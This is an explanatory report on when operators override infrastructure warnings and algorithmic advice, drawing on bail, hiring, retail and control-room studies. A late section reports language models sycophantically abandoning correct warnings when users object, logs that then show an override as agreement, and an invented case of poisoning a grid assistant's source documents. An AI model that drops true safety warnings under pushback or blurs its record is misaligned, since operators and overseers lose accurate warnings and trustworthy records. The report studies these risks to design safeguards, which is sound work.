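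Evacuating the mine and closing the bridge did not make the rock any less likely to fall, so the collapses showed that the warnings were right. If engineers had stabilised the slope instead, nobody would know whether it would have fallen without that work.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they became well known only when a collapse followed. If the pit wall had slowed down and the miners had returned a week later, few people outside Utah would have heard about it. Yet precautions with no disaster afterwards should be common. At Marzocchi and Woo's threshold for evacuating the area around Vesuvius, nine out of ten evacuations would be false alarms. Published rescues therefore make warnings look more reliable than they are, and published accidents make overrides look worse than they are, so a collection that includes both is still biased towards obeying the warning.

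### An experiment that tried both options

A retailer can avoid this problem by keeping a product in some shops and removing it from others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a US retailer of replacement car parts. A forecasting tool recommended removing parts that sold too slowly to justify their shelf space. The company's merchants, who choose the stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The retailer wanted to know whether the merchants were acting out of pride or on information the tool lacked.

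For 12 months, the retailer followed the tool in a random selection of about 15% of stores for each part and let the merchants' overrides stand in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The loss came from established parts and parts in decline, which made up most of the stock. For parts that were new to the market, overrides raised profits by more than 23%.

The tool had no long sales record for a new part, but merchants could ask the original manufacturer how it was selling. Car dealers usually handle repairs while a car is under warranty and buy the parts from these manufacturers, so the manufacturers could see sales before most customers came to an independent shop for the part. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and manufacturers had such conversations all the time.

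The gain on new parts is better established than the overall loss. In several of the study's statistical checks, the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, while the difference for new parts was clear throughout. The experiment also tested only overrides in which merchants kept something the tool would have removed. An operator who keeps a pipeline running despite an alarm is also choosing to leave things as they are, but has far more to lose.

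### When only one outcome is visible

In many other settings, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Nobody learns whether a defendant would have been arrested again if a judge detains him, or how well an applicant would have done the job if a manager rejects her. This is called the selective-labels problem, because the true answer, or "label", exists only for people who received one of the two decisions.

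Infrastructure has the same problem wherever a precaution removes the danger. When a company replaces a damp transformer bushing, it never learns when the old one would have failed in service.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that filled routine service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could overrule it. A manager made an exception by hiring one applicant while another with a higher rating went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% to 7% less time. Length of stay mattered because the median worker left after 99 days, including weeks of paid training.

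To estimate how rejected applicants would have done, the researchers looked at people whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Among them, green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellow ones, and the 4% difference could easily be chance. In the six firms with output data, there was no sign that exceptions improved productivity, so managers did not appear to be trading length of stay for more productive workers.

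The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. They did not identify individual managers who consistently beat the test.

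### What quasi-random assignment reveals

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) dealt with selective labels by using the way a court assigned its judges. The data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

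The recorded outcomes alone were almost useless for working out what share of judges did worse than the algorithm. Depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about everyone in detention, that share could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

But the court ran day and night, and its judges worked on a rota. Which judge a defendant got depended on when the police arrested him, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar defendants on average. This is quasi-random assignment, where ordinary procedure assigns cases roughly as a lottery would in an experiment. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show what would probably have happened if stricter judges had released the kind of defendant they detained.

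Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble. They extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, which implied that 14.7% of all defendants would have got into trouble if released, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges did release. Judges released 83% of defendants, so the estimate implies a rate of only about 9% among those they detained. That figure is very uncertain, because a small error in the 14.7% becomes a large error in the rate for the detained minority. Still, it provides little evidence that judges were detaining the riskier defendants.

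An estimated 90% of the judges in the study did worse than the algorithm, and overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result.

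### Separating skill from caution

A judge may override an algorithm because she disagrees about who is dangerous or because she wants to release fewer people whatever their risk. The researchers separated these two reasons by comparing her with the algorithm at her own release rate. A pipeline company would need to make a similar comparison, since an operator who stops the pipeline for nearly every alarm will catch nearly every leak without any skill.

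Suppose three operators each receive 1,000 alarms from the invented detector, of which 87 are real.

| | Stops | Leaks caught | Leaks caught if the same number of stops were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator A** | 500 | 80 | 44 |
| **Operator B** | 500 | 40 | 44 |
| **Operator C** | 900 | 80 | 78 |

Operators A and C catch the same number of leaks, but only A is good at telling true alarms from false ones. Operator B does slightly worse than chance, as most of the bail judges apparently did.

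Even a skilled operator can override too many alarms. Of the 500 alarms Operator A overrides, 7 (1.4%) are leaks, but with the costs used earlier, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.4%. Her needless stops and missed leaks would cost $434 million in total, compared with $183 million for stopping for all 1,000 alarms. She is much better than chance at choosing which alarms to override, but the company would still save money by making her stop for every alarm or, better, by getting her to override only the alarms she is surest are false.

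### The minority who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck is unlikely to explain all of their success, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict her results in the second half. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for similar defendants. Experience made no detectable difference, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

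The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems when setting bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable benefit. Operators who have just heard about a rupture on another line may overreact in the same way.

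Angelova and colleagues cite similarly mixed results in medicine. Abaluck and others found that most departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat could not be justified by measurable differences between patients. Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

Even when a skilled minority exists, an owner may not be able to tell who belongs to it. With 37,855 cases, the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. It may be easier to identify the circumstances in which people have useful information. The parts retailer could let merchants decide about new products without first working out which merchants were best. A pipeline company could give more weight to an override when the operator has information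 that the software doesn't receive, such as a call from a crew that has just opened a valve.

### Shadow operation and simulators

An owner can learn more about a new warning system by running it in shadow operation before anyone relies on it. The software receives live data and records when it would have sounded an alarm, but operators don't see these alarms, so the alarms can't change the outcomes. Engineers can later compare the recorded alarms with the leaks that crews found and with what the operators did.

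Shadow operation can't show how operators would react to the alarms. If an operator stops the line for her own reasons and nobody inspects it, the engineers also won't know whether a silent alarm at that moment was correct. And somebody has to decide beforehand when to reveal an alarm to the operators, since an owner could hardly defend hiding a strong sign of a rupture for the sake of a trial.

In a simulator, researchers decide whether there is a leak, so they always know the right answer. They can also present the same event to different operators with and without advice, and have begun to test AI advice this way in simulated control rooms. But operators know that no real pipe will burst. Researchers also have to make faults much more common than they are in practice, or they would wait months for one, and people respond to alarms more readily when more of them are true. Simulators are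 therefore better for testing whether a display helps people recognise a leak than for estimating how often operators override alarms in an ordinary year.

### How far the findings carry to rare disasters

About 15% of released defendants got into trouble, and service workers often quit, so researchers had thousands of bad outcomes to analyse. A pipeline company may have only a handful of ruptures in a decade. If its operators override 150 alarms and none is a leak, the true share of leaks among such alarms could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. To show that the share is below the 0.4% threshold, the company would need about 750 overrides in a row without a leak. Several companies could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, but only if their pipelines and detectors were similar enough.

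Averages are also less informative when one event can outweigh all the others. Angelova and colleagues found that 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society. That check works when serious offences are common enough to count. Pipeline ruptures are rare, so a reckless policy could go years without one and look better than a good policy that happened to have one.

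Rare failures also leave an algorithm with little data to learn from. That is a reason to distrust the algorithm but not to trust an operator instead, because she may have no more information than it does about a kind of failure that nobody on site has seen before. The merchants did beat the tool on new parts, but they had manufacturers to ask.

The bail study may understate how well operators do when they override a warning, because operators can often check before deciding, by looking at another gauge or sending someone to the site. The judges in the study usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything.

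### What an owner could measure

An owner can check whether operators' reasons for overriding alarms are sound without waiting for a rupture. An innocent explanation usually implies something that someone can test within minutes or hours, as column separation did at Marshall. If an operator blames a faulty meter, for example, a technician should find the fault. An owner who kept override records could work out how often each explanation was correct, and for which operators and parts of the line.

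Operators won't always check an explanation they already believe, so the owner could inspect a random sample of overrides. At $20,000 per inspection, the price in the invented pipeline example, checking 15 of the 150 overrides would cost $300,000. The sample would probably miss the one real leak among the 150, but it would give a fair estimate of how often the operators' explanations are right, because the overrides would be chosen at random and not by the operators.

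Copying the retailer's experiment would be more expensive. The company could stop the line after a random 15% of overrides, against the operator's wishes. This would be easier to defend than randomly ignoring alarms, because it would only add stops. But with 150 overrides and $200,000 per needless stop, it would cost about $4.5 million. For leaks, an inspection gives much the same information for less. This kind of trial makes more sense where stopping is cheap.

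Pipeline operators work in shifts, as the bail judges did, so a company might also be able to compare them without an experiment. It would have to compare operators who are on duty at similar times, because pumps may start more often in the morning, for example, and change the mix of alarms. If two operators receive a similar mix over several years and one's explanations turn out to be wrong twice as often, the difference is probably in how they judge alarms. The company can then find out what the better operator looks at, even if neither has ever had a real leak.

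## What changes when the adviser is an AI model?

An AI model's advice is harder to check than a fixed-threshold alarm, and a language model may withdraw its advice when the operator objects. Few control rooms used AI advice in 2025 and 2026, so the evidence on how operators treat it comes mostly from small trials and from experiments outside infrastructure.

### Where operators receive AI advice

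Power grid operators have gone furthest in using AI advisers. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses GridOptions to prevent congestion (overloads on lines and other equipment). The tool recommends switching actions that reroute power, according to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues in *GridOptions Tool*. It searches for a range of good plans instead of learning a rule from past data, so some weaknesses of learned models matter less here.

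Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. All eight completed the practice tasks, four of them flawlessly, and their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. But the test included no poor recommendations, so it can't show whether the operators would notice one. Two of the five evaluators worked for TenneT.

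Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, says its operators hardly used an AI tool called Optimizer until the company automated it. The tool recommended which reserves to activate when electricity supply and demand didn't match. Operators avoided it partly because it took too much time, and they asked why a machine should suddenly do better than people with decades of experience. Those who never opened the tool were not overriding its recommendations, because they hadn't seen any. The company brought in interns to increase its use, then turned it into an autopilot between January and May 2025. The autopilot now activates the reserves itself, and operators check the results. This is the company's own account, and it gives no error rates.

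Most other projects are still trials or proposals. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes projects to bring AI into Britain's electricity control room, including one with Tapestry, part of Alphabet's research arm X. NESO also reviewed software for rerouting power and found that only a handful of grid companies were in the early stages of using machine learning, and that the user interfaces were not yet developed enough for control rooms.

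Swiss Federal Railways has a system that monitors trains and offers new routes in real time, and Germany's Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. But traditional railway systems rely heavily on operations research (mathematical planning methods) rather than machine learning, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. Air traffic control supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace without an integrated tool to advise them, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes an AI adviser for this task. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) covers tests of AI agents, not routine use.

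There is less evidence about AI advice in leak detection and structural monitoring. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* lists pipelines and transmission towers among the assets that drones and robots help to inspect, but finding a fault during an inspection is a different task from advising an operator to stop a pump. Suppliers' claims about AI leak detection are worth following up, but a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate and the test conditions.

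### Unfamiliar conditions

A learned model may fail in conditions that its training data did not cover. ACAT, an experimental neural network from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommends how to prepare a grid for the sudden loss of a line or transformer. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues explain in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) that its developers trained it on simulations of a single grid with a fixed layout. If engineers had changed that layout, ACAT's earlier results would have been poor evidence that its next recommendation was sound.

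According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, an AI system in a new situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. A repeated response is especially hard to spot because it looks like normal advice.

One safeguard is to record the conditions under which engineers have tested the model. In *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*, Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues propose this for automated drilling, with limits on rock type, pressure and temperature. Software could then alert the operator when a reading is outside the limits, but it would miss an unfamiliar combination of readings that are each within them.

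### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When it estimates a 9% chance of a leak, there should be a leak in about 9 of every 100 such cases.

An AI model can overstate the chance of a leak because real leaks are so rare that developers may add simulated ones to its training data. Suppose half the training examples contain a leak, and the model gives a certain pressure pattern a 90% chance of being one. The pattern is then nine times as likely to appear with a leak as without. On a real pipeline with leaks in 1 of every 1,000 periods, the same pattern means the chance of a leak is only about 0.9%.

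The invented pipeline's threshold is 0.4%, so the operator should stop it at either figure. But if the model gave 50%, the pattern would be equally likely with or without a leak, so the real chance of a leak would still be the base rate of 0.1%. An operator who believed the 50% would stop the pipeline for no reason. Engineers can correct the figures if they know how common leaks were in the training data, but the operator can't do this from the information on the screen.

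A model that understates the danger is worse and harder to catch. If a model puts the chance of a leak at 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 such cases in a row without a leak to confirm that the true rate is no higher. Simulated leaks can supply more tests, but the result then depends on how well the simulator imitates a real pipeline.

### Stated reasons

A language model can give a true and relevant reason that had no effect on its recommendation. Engineers can test for this by changing the data. If the model recommends a shutdown and gives a pressure drop at a particular station as the reason, they can remove the drop from a copy of the data and run the model again. If it still recommends a shutdown, the drop probably wasn't necessary for the recommendation. Engineers have to do this before the system enters service, since an operator has no time for it during an alarm.

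The reason the model gives may be a poor guide to how the model works, but it still points her to evidence. She can check whether the stated fact is true, and that may be enough for her to act.

But the evidence should come from outside the model's own sources. *SoK* gives an invented example of a grid assistant that draws on manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of the sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure. An operator who looked up that source would find that it agreed with the recommendation, but a meter reading might not.

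### Experiments with AI advice

A good experiment would give experienced operators both right and wrong AI advice and count how often they followed each. The control-room experiments come close in different ways, but they are small or rely on students.

Wenskovitch and colleagues ran a pilot test of ACAT with one experienced participant in a realistic replica of a grid control room. The participant worked through seven scenarios, each once with ACAT's recommendation and once without, and was free to ignore the recommendation. The researchers estimated mental workload from heart rate. Of the six scenarios with enough data, workload was clearly higher with ACAT in three and clearly higher without it in one. Evaluating advice takes effort, so even good advice may not help a busy operator.

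*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same laboratory, scored solutions partly by how much they disturbed the grid. On this measure, the operator and AI together did at least as well as the operator alone in 57% of scenarios, and better than the AI alone in 83%. If these were the same seven scenarios, 57% is four of them, which is too few to show that the advice helped. The 83% figure suggests that the operator improved on the AI's plans, but it also comes from very few cases.

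*Shadow operator* (2023) tested whether people would take over from a failing algorithm. Two trainee operators supervised automatic control of a simulated plant that separates air into its component gases. When the algorithm began making wrong decisions, neither took over in less than 114 seconds in any of three tasks. The operator who had trained with the algorithm reacted sooner, but each condition had only one person, so individual differences could explain the result. The algorithm acted by itself, so the operators had to notice an error rather than judge a recommendation.

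Studies using a simulated formaldehyde plant have had larger samples. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23 with different kinds of support, one of which included AI. Their average age was 25. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which used the same simulator, the AI displayed the likely cause of a failure and steps to prevent it before the alarm sounded. Participants had to acknowledge the advice before following it, which recorded when they agreed but not whether they had checked anything first.

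The clearest figures on following and overriding AI advice come from research outside control rooms. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right in 75% of trials.

| Share of all trials | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| **Overrode** | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Participants overrode 39% of the AI's wrong advice and 28% of its right advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. They were right in at most 64% of trials, even assuming that every override of wrong advice led to the right answer. Always following the AI would have made them right in 75%. More detailed displays didn't improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong (their sensitivity, in signal detection terms). One display made people more willing to follow the AI than another did (a shift in their criterion),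 so they followed more right advice (77% against 68%) but overrode less wrong advice (35% against 44%).

An experienced operator with other instruments might do much better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, warns that many use lay participants and that about a third used a simulated AI instead of a real one. An advantage of a simulated AI is that researchers can decide when it is wrong. Researchers at Ohio State University ran an experiment on patient monitoring with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. They argued in *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that tests should cover good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Such a test of GridOptions would include some switching plans that overload another line.

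### Language models that give way

Operators can argue with a language model, which they can't do with an alarm. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and others in which models changed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

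Language models differ widely in how often they abandon a correct answer when someone objects without giving a reason. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions they had reliably answered correctly. After such an objection, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 38.6% of its correct answers, Mistral-7B 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B only 0.8%. An infrastructure owner therefore can't rely on an average across language models and has to test the one it plans to use.

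*Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges turned models' correct answers into incorrect ones but did not repair incorrect ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, found that the same kind of challenge could lead a model to correct itself if it could reason before answering. The findings may be compatible, because *Not One Belief* dealt with short factual answers. If so, a control-room assistant should work through the readings again before it responds to an objection.

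Instructions can also help, but not reliably. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that telling the model Qwen not to defer to users raised its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points. Letting models reason made all three that were tested less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but its effect on switches from correct to wrong answers varied by model.

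These experiments used general questions, not warnings about pipelines or grids, and the three small models are far weaker than today's best models. The results may still be relevant to an owner that wants to run a small model on its own computers for security reasons.

A model should sometimes change its advice. If the operator reports a pump start that the software had no data on, a leak is less likely, as in the earlier calculation. But the model should change its advice more readily when the alarm is false than when it is real.

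Suppose a language model passes on the invented detector's alarms, 8.7% of which are true, and the operator objects to all of them. If the model then withdraws 40% of the true alarms and 40% of the false ones, a withdrawal carries no information, and the chance of a leak is still 8.7%. If it withdraws 20% of the true alarms and 60% of the false ones, the chance of a leak after a withdrawal falls to about 3%. That is still well above the 0.4% threshold, so the operator should stop even though the model now agrees with her.

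### A record of agreement

If an AI model drops a warning when the operator disagrees, the record can make it look as if they agreed from the start. Suppose a model recommends shutting down segment 4, the operator replies that a pump start explains the reading, and the model then agrees and recommends that she keep monitoring. If the company stores only the final recommendation, the record shows an operator who followed advice. Anyone investigating a leak would then look for a fault in the model and miss that the operator had rejected its first warning.

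This would also distort the company's statistics. If operators objected to 150 warnings and the model withdrew its warning 46% of the time, 69 overrides would look like compliance. The problem would be worse with a system that learns continuously from operators' feedback, such as the planned grid assistant that Mussi and colleagues describe. If such a system counts every override as proof of a false alarm, it will learn to stop giving warnings that operators dislike, including true ones that nobody checked.

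Even when a model does not change its advice, the record of that advice may be unclear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false statements in five languages and found that models obscured their objections with indirect wording and phrases of agreement. If a model wrote "That's a reasonable explanation, though it may be worth confirming the pressure", a reader could take it as a warning or as mere politeness.

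The simplest remedy is to save the first warning, with its probability and the readings it was based on, before the operator can reply. Any later change should be a separate entry that includes the new fact that prompted it. Hnatushenko and colleagues propose a similar log for drilling, which would record the inputs, the chosen action, up to three rejected alternatives, the confidence in each and any human override. The system would normally keep only the last 60 seconds of detailed data and would save them permanently after an override, but 60 seconds would be far too short for a slow leak.

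### What the system can do after an override

Designers can have a system do nothing more after someone overrules it, or have it take a further step, such as sending a reminder. The options depend on how much time is left. Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and bringing in another generator takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes to decide, and a reminder after 10 minutes would be too late.

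Repeating the warning takes little effort and protects against forgetting. It could also have helped the night shift at Marshall, who said nobody had told them about the evening's alarms. But a repeat based on the same evidence gives the operator no new reason to stop, as at San Pedro Bay, and it can add to the cry-wolf effect. A repeat is more useful if it depends on a test of her explanation for the warning. If she attributes it to a vapour gap that should fill in 20 minutes, the system can wait that long and warn her again only if the pressure hasn't recovered.

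Asking operators for a reason makes that kind of test possible, because they have to give an explanation that somebody can check. It also takes time away from the emergency. If Washington Metro's controllers had spent one minute explaining each of the 8,000 weekly track-circuit alarms, they would have needed 133 hours a week. People in a hurry tend to pick the first item on a menu, and some may follow bad advice to avoid filling in the form. Designers can limit the burden by asking only when the danger is serious and the operator is about to carry on despite the warning.

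Notifying a second person can bring in someone who has not already settled on an explanation. But at Marshall, the on-call supervisor heard the crew's account and favoured another restart. The second person should therefore see the original warning and the raw readings before hearing the operator's view. They must also be awake, qualified and able to answer before the deadline for a decision. If the graded version of the hypothetical detector prompted a call only for "probable" leaks, there would be at most 100 calls instead of 1,094, but 15 of the 95 real leaks would go without a call. An operator may resent being reported each time she uses her judgement, and may start following advice that she has good reason to reject.

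Handing the decision to an interlock works even if nobody believes the alarm, but the operator then can't prevent a stop when the alarm is false. This is acceptable for the invented pipeline, because an alarm's 8.7% chance of being correct is far above the 0.4% threshold for stopping. On a grid where a needless disconnection cost $10 million and a correct one avoided $50 million of damage, the threshold would be 16.7%, and an interlock acting on equally reliable alarms would lose money on average.

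An interlock that acts on the AI's assessment also conflicts with the operator's authority. Hnatushenko and colleagues argue that a person should always be able to override the AI and should never be overridden by it. An interlock that acts on a measured limit is consistent with that rule, because the owner sets the limit beforehand and it applies whether the AI is right or wrong. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* cites international guidance that allows for such non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls.

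At Marshall, an interlock could have stopped the pumps once the pressure had stayed near zero for ten minutes, enforcing the company's own rule. It would also have interrupted some harmless starts in which oil was slowly filling a real gap. The owner could let the operator extend the time once if a second person agreed. The interlock would need its own pressure sensor, because a fault in a sensor it shared with the AI could disable both.

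## Does it change decisions when someone must answer for them on record?

Having to answer for a decision can make people check more carefully, but it can also make them choose whatever is easiest to defend. The effect depends largely on whether they must answer for how they reached the decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers compare the two in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, which looks at intelligence analysts. Like people who handle infrastructure warnings, these analysts have to spot rare dangers in ambiguous evidence.

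### Answering for the method or for the result

Suppose an operator overrides 30 leak warnings a year, and on average one in 150 of the warnings she overrides is real. In a given year, there is an 82% chance that none of them is. If the owner looks only at results, he will learn very little about her judgement in most years, and in a bad year he may punish her for a decision that was no worse than the other 29. Reviewing how she made each decision would give him 30 cases a year to examine.

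People can also manipulate the results they are judged on. Tetlock and Mellers cite the food company H. J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company. An operator scored on the share of her overrides that proved correct could likewise raise her score by letting obviously false alarms pile up and overriding them all.

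Process accountability can become a ritual. An operator can tick a box to confirm that she compared the meters without having thought about what they showed. Many organisations therefore combine process and outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers describe a system in finance where people are rewarded for their profits but can lose their jobs if they exceeded the firm's risk limits to make them. A pipeline company could likewise hold a crew to account for pumping past a ten-minute limit, even if there turned out to be no leak.

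### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on how accountability affects judgements and choices. They found that accountability usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, but didn't know their audience's views. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that, for accountability to help, people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

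These conditions make sense if people look for the easiest way to satisfy their audience. Someone who knows the audience's opinion can adopt it, but someone who doesn't has to think of several possible objections and check the decision against them. A person who has already committed to a decision, however, tends to look for arguments in its favour. A control room should therefore ask the crew for an explanation before the first restart, because by the third they have two earlier decisions to defend.

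Operators usually know what their managers want, so it is hard to make them answer to someone whose views they don't know. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants in most laboratory studies didn't know which procedures their evaluators would consider good. In an organisation with well-known rules, the safest course may be to follow the usual practice even if it is defective. If everyone at Marshall accepted column separation as an explanation, requiring an analyst to justify a diagnosis to colleagues might have changed nothing. A reviewer from another site, whose opinions the analyst didn't know, would come closer to the laboratory conditions.

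Patil and colleagues also suggest that the tone of the request matters. "Justify your decision" implies suspicion, while "help us understand why you see it this way" treats the person as someone with knowledge to offer. Researchers may have used the friendlier tone more often in the experiments where process accountability did better, which could explain part of its apparent advantage.

Outcome accountability could also make operators less willing to follow advice. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a decision rule the researchers gave them, and tried to find something better. That would be useful if the rule were poor, but an operator who tries to outdo a good leak detector may do worse than one who follows it.

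Accountability can also change how often people act without making them any better at recognising danger. Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to explain that, unless accountability improves people's analysis or information, it can only reduce misses by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. Extra caution from fear of blame may still be worthwhile on the invented pipeline, where a missed leak costs far more than a needless stop, but it could do harm on a power grid where needless disconnections are expensive.

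### People working with automated aids

Few experiments have tested how accountability affects people who work with automation. Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), found only two.

The main study followed earlier research on automation bias. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. The computer failed to mention six events. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who only had the gauges. On six other occasions the computer gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right. Students with the computer still did better overall,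 responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that only process accountability helps, since both groups answered for how well they did. The task may explain the result, because participants could nearly always find the right answer by checking more reliable instruments, so anyone who wanted to do well knew how. An operator with one doubtful pressure gauge may want to be right just as much but have nothing better to check.

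The other study Wilkins found had similar results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, imposed accountability on pilots in a simulated cockpit and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. They may have been more careful to begin with, in which case requiring other pilots to sign for their decisions wouldn't make those pilots equally careful. Professionals may also feel accountable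 already, so an experiment would add less to what they feel.

In a small experiment by Wilkins, 40 people played a game with an automated partner and no authority figure in the room. Half of them expected an interview afterwards. The two groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in their scores, but Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. It is also unknown how long such effects last. The prospect of an interview might keep a student alert for an hour, but an operator has to fill in the same form for years.

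This research is a better guide to people who trust a machine too much than to people who dismiss its warnings. Accountability could help with both problems by making people check other instruments. But it could also make an operator follow every warning without checking, so that nobody can blame her for ignoring one.

### A recommendation on the record

A recorded recommendation can change a decision even if it contains no new information, because it changes what the decision maker stands to lose. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. When the algorithm recommended leniency, judges became more lenient in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge, who could point to it if a released defendant committed a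 violent crime.

The judges' choices fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a judge might also follow a recommendation because it is persuasive or saves the effort of thinking. The earlier pipeline example shows the incentive. A needless stop caused the operator 1 unit of trouble and a missed leak caused her 5, so she stopped only if the chance of a leak was above 16.7%. Suppose she now gets less blame for following a recommendation and more for going against it.

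| What is on record | Trouble from a needless stop | Trouble from a missed leak | She stops if the chance of a leak is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No recommendation** | 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| **"Stop the line"** | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |
| **"Keep running"** | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |

When the probability of a leak is 8.7%, a recorded recommendation to stop changes her decision for the better. But a recommendation to keep running would make her carry on even if she believed, from her own gauges, that the chance of a leak was 50%. An owner who adds recommendations to a warning system therefore needs to be especially sure that any recommendation to keep running is right.

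Following the advice may not protect her completely. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that managers and other observers may blame users for a bad outcome even when the users were right to trust the system. Experiments with mock jurors have tested whether following AI advice protects people in court. But her decision at 02:40 depends on how she expects others to judge her, even if she is wrong.

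### Responsibility without a choice

People can also feel less responsible because a system has left them nothing to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each one, a simulated AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

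Participants who were allowed only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had known less about what was going on. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

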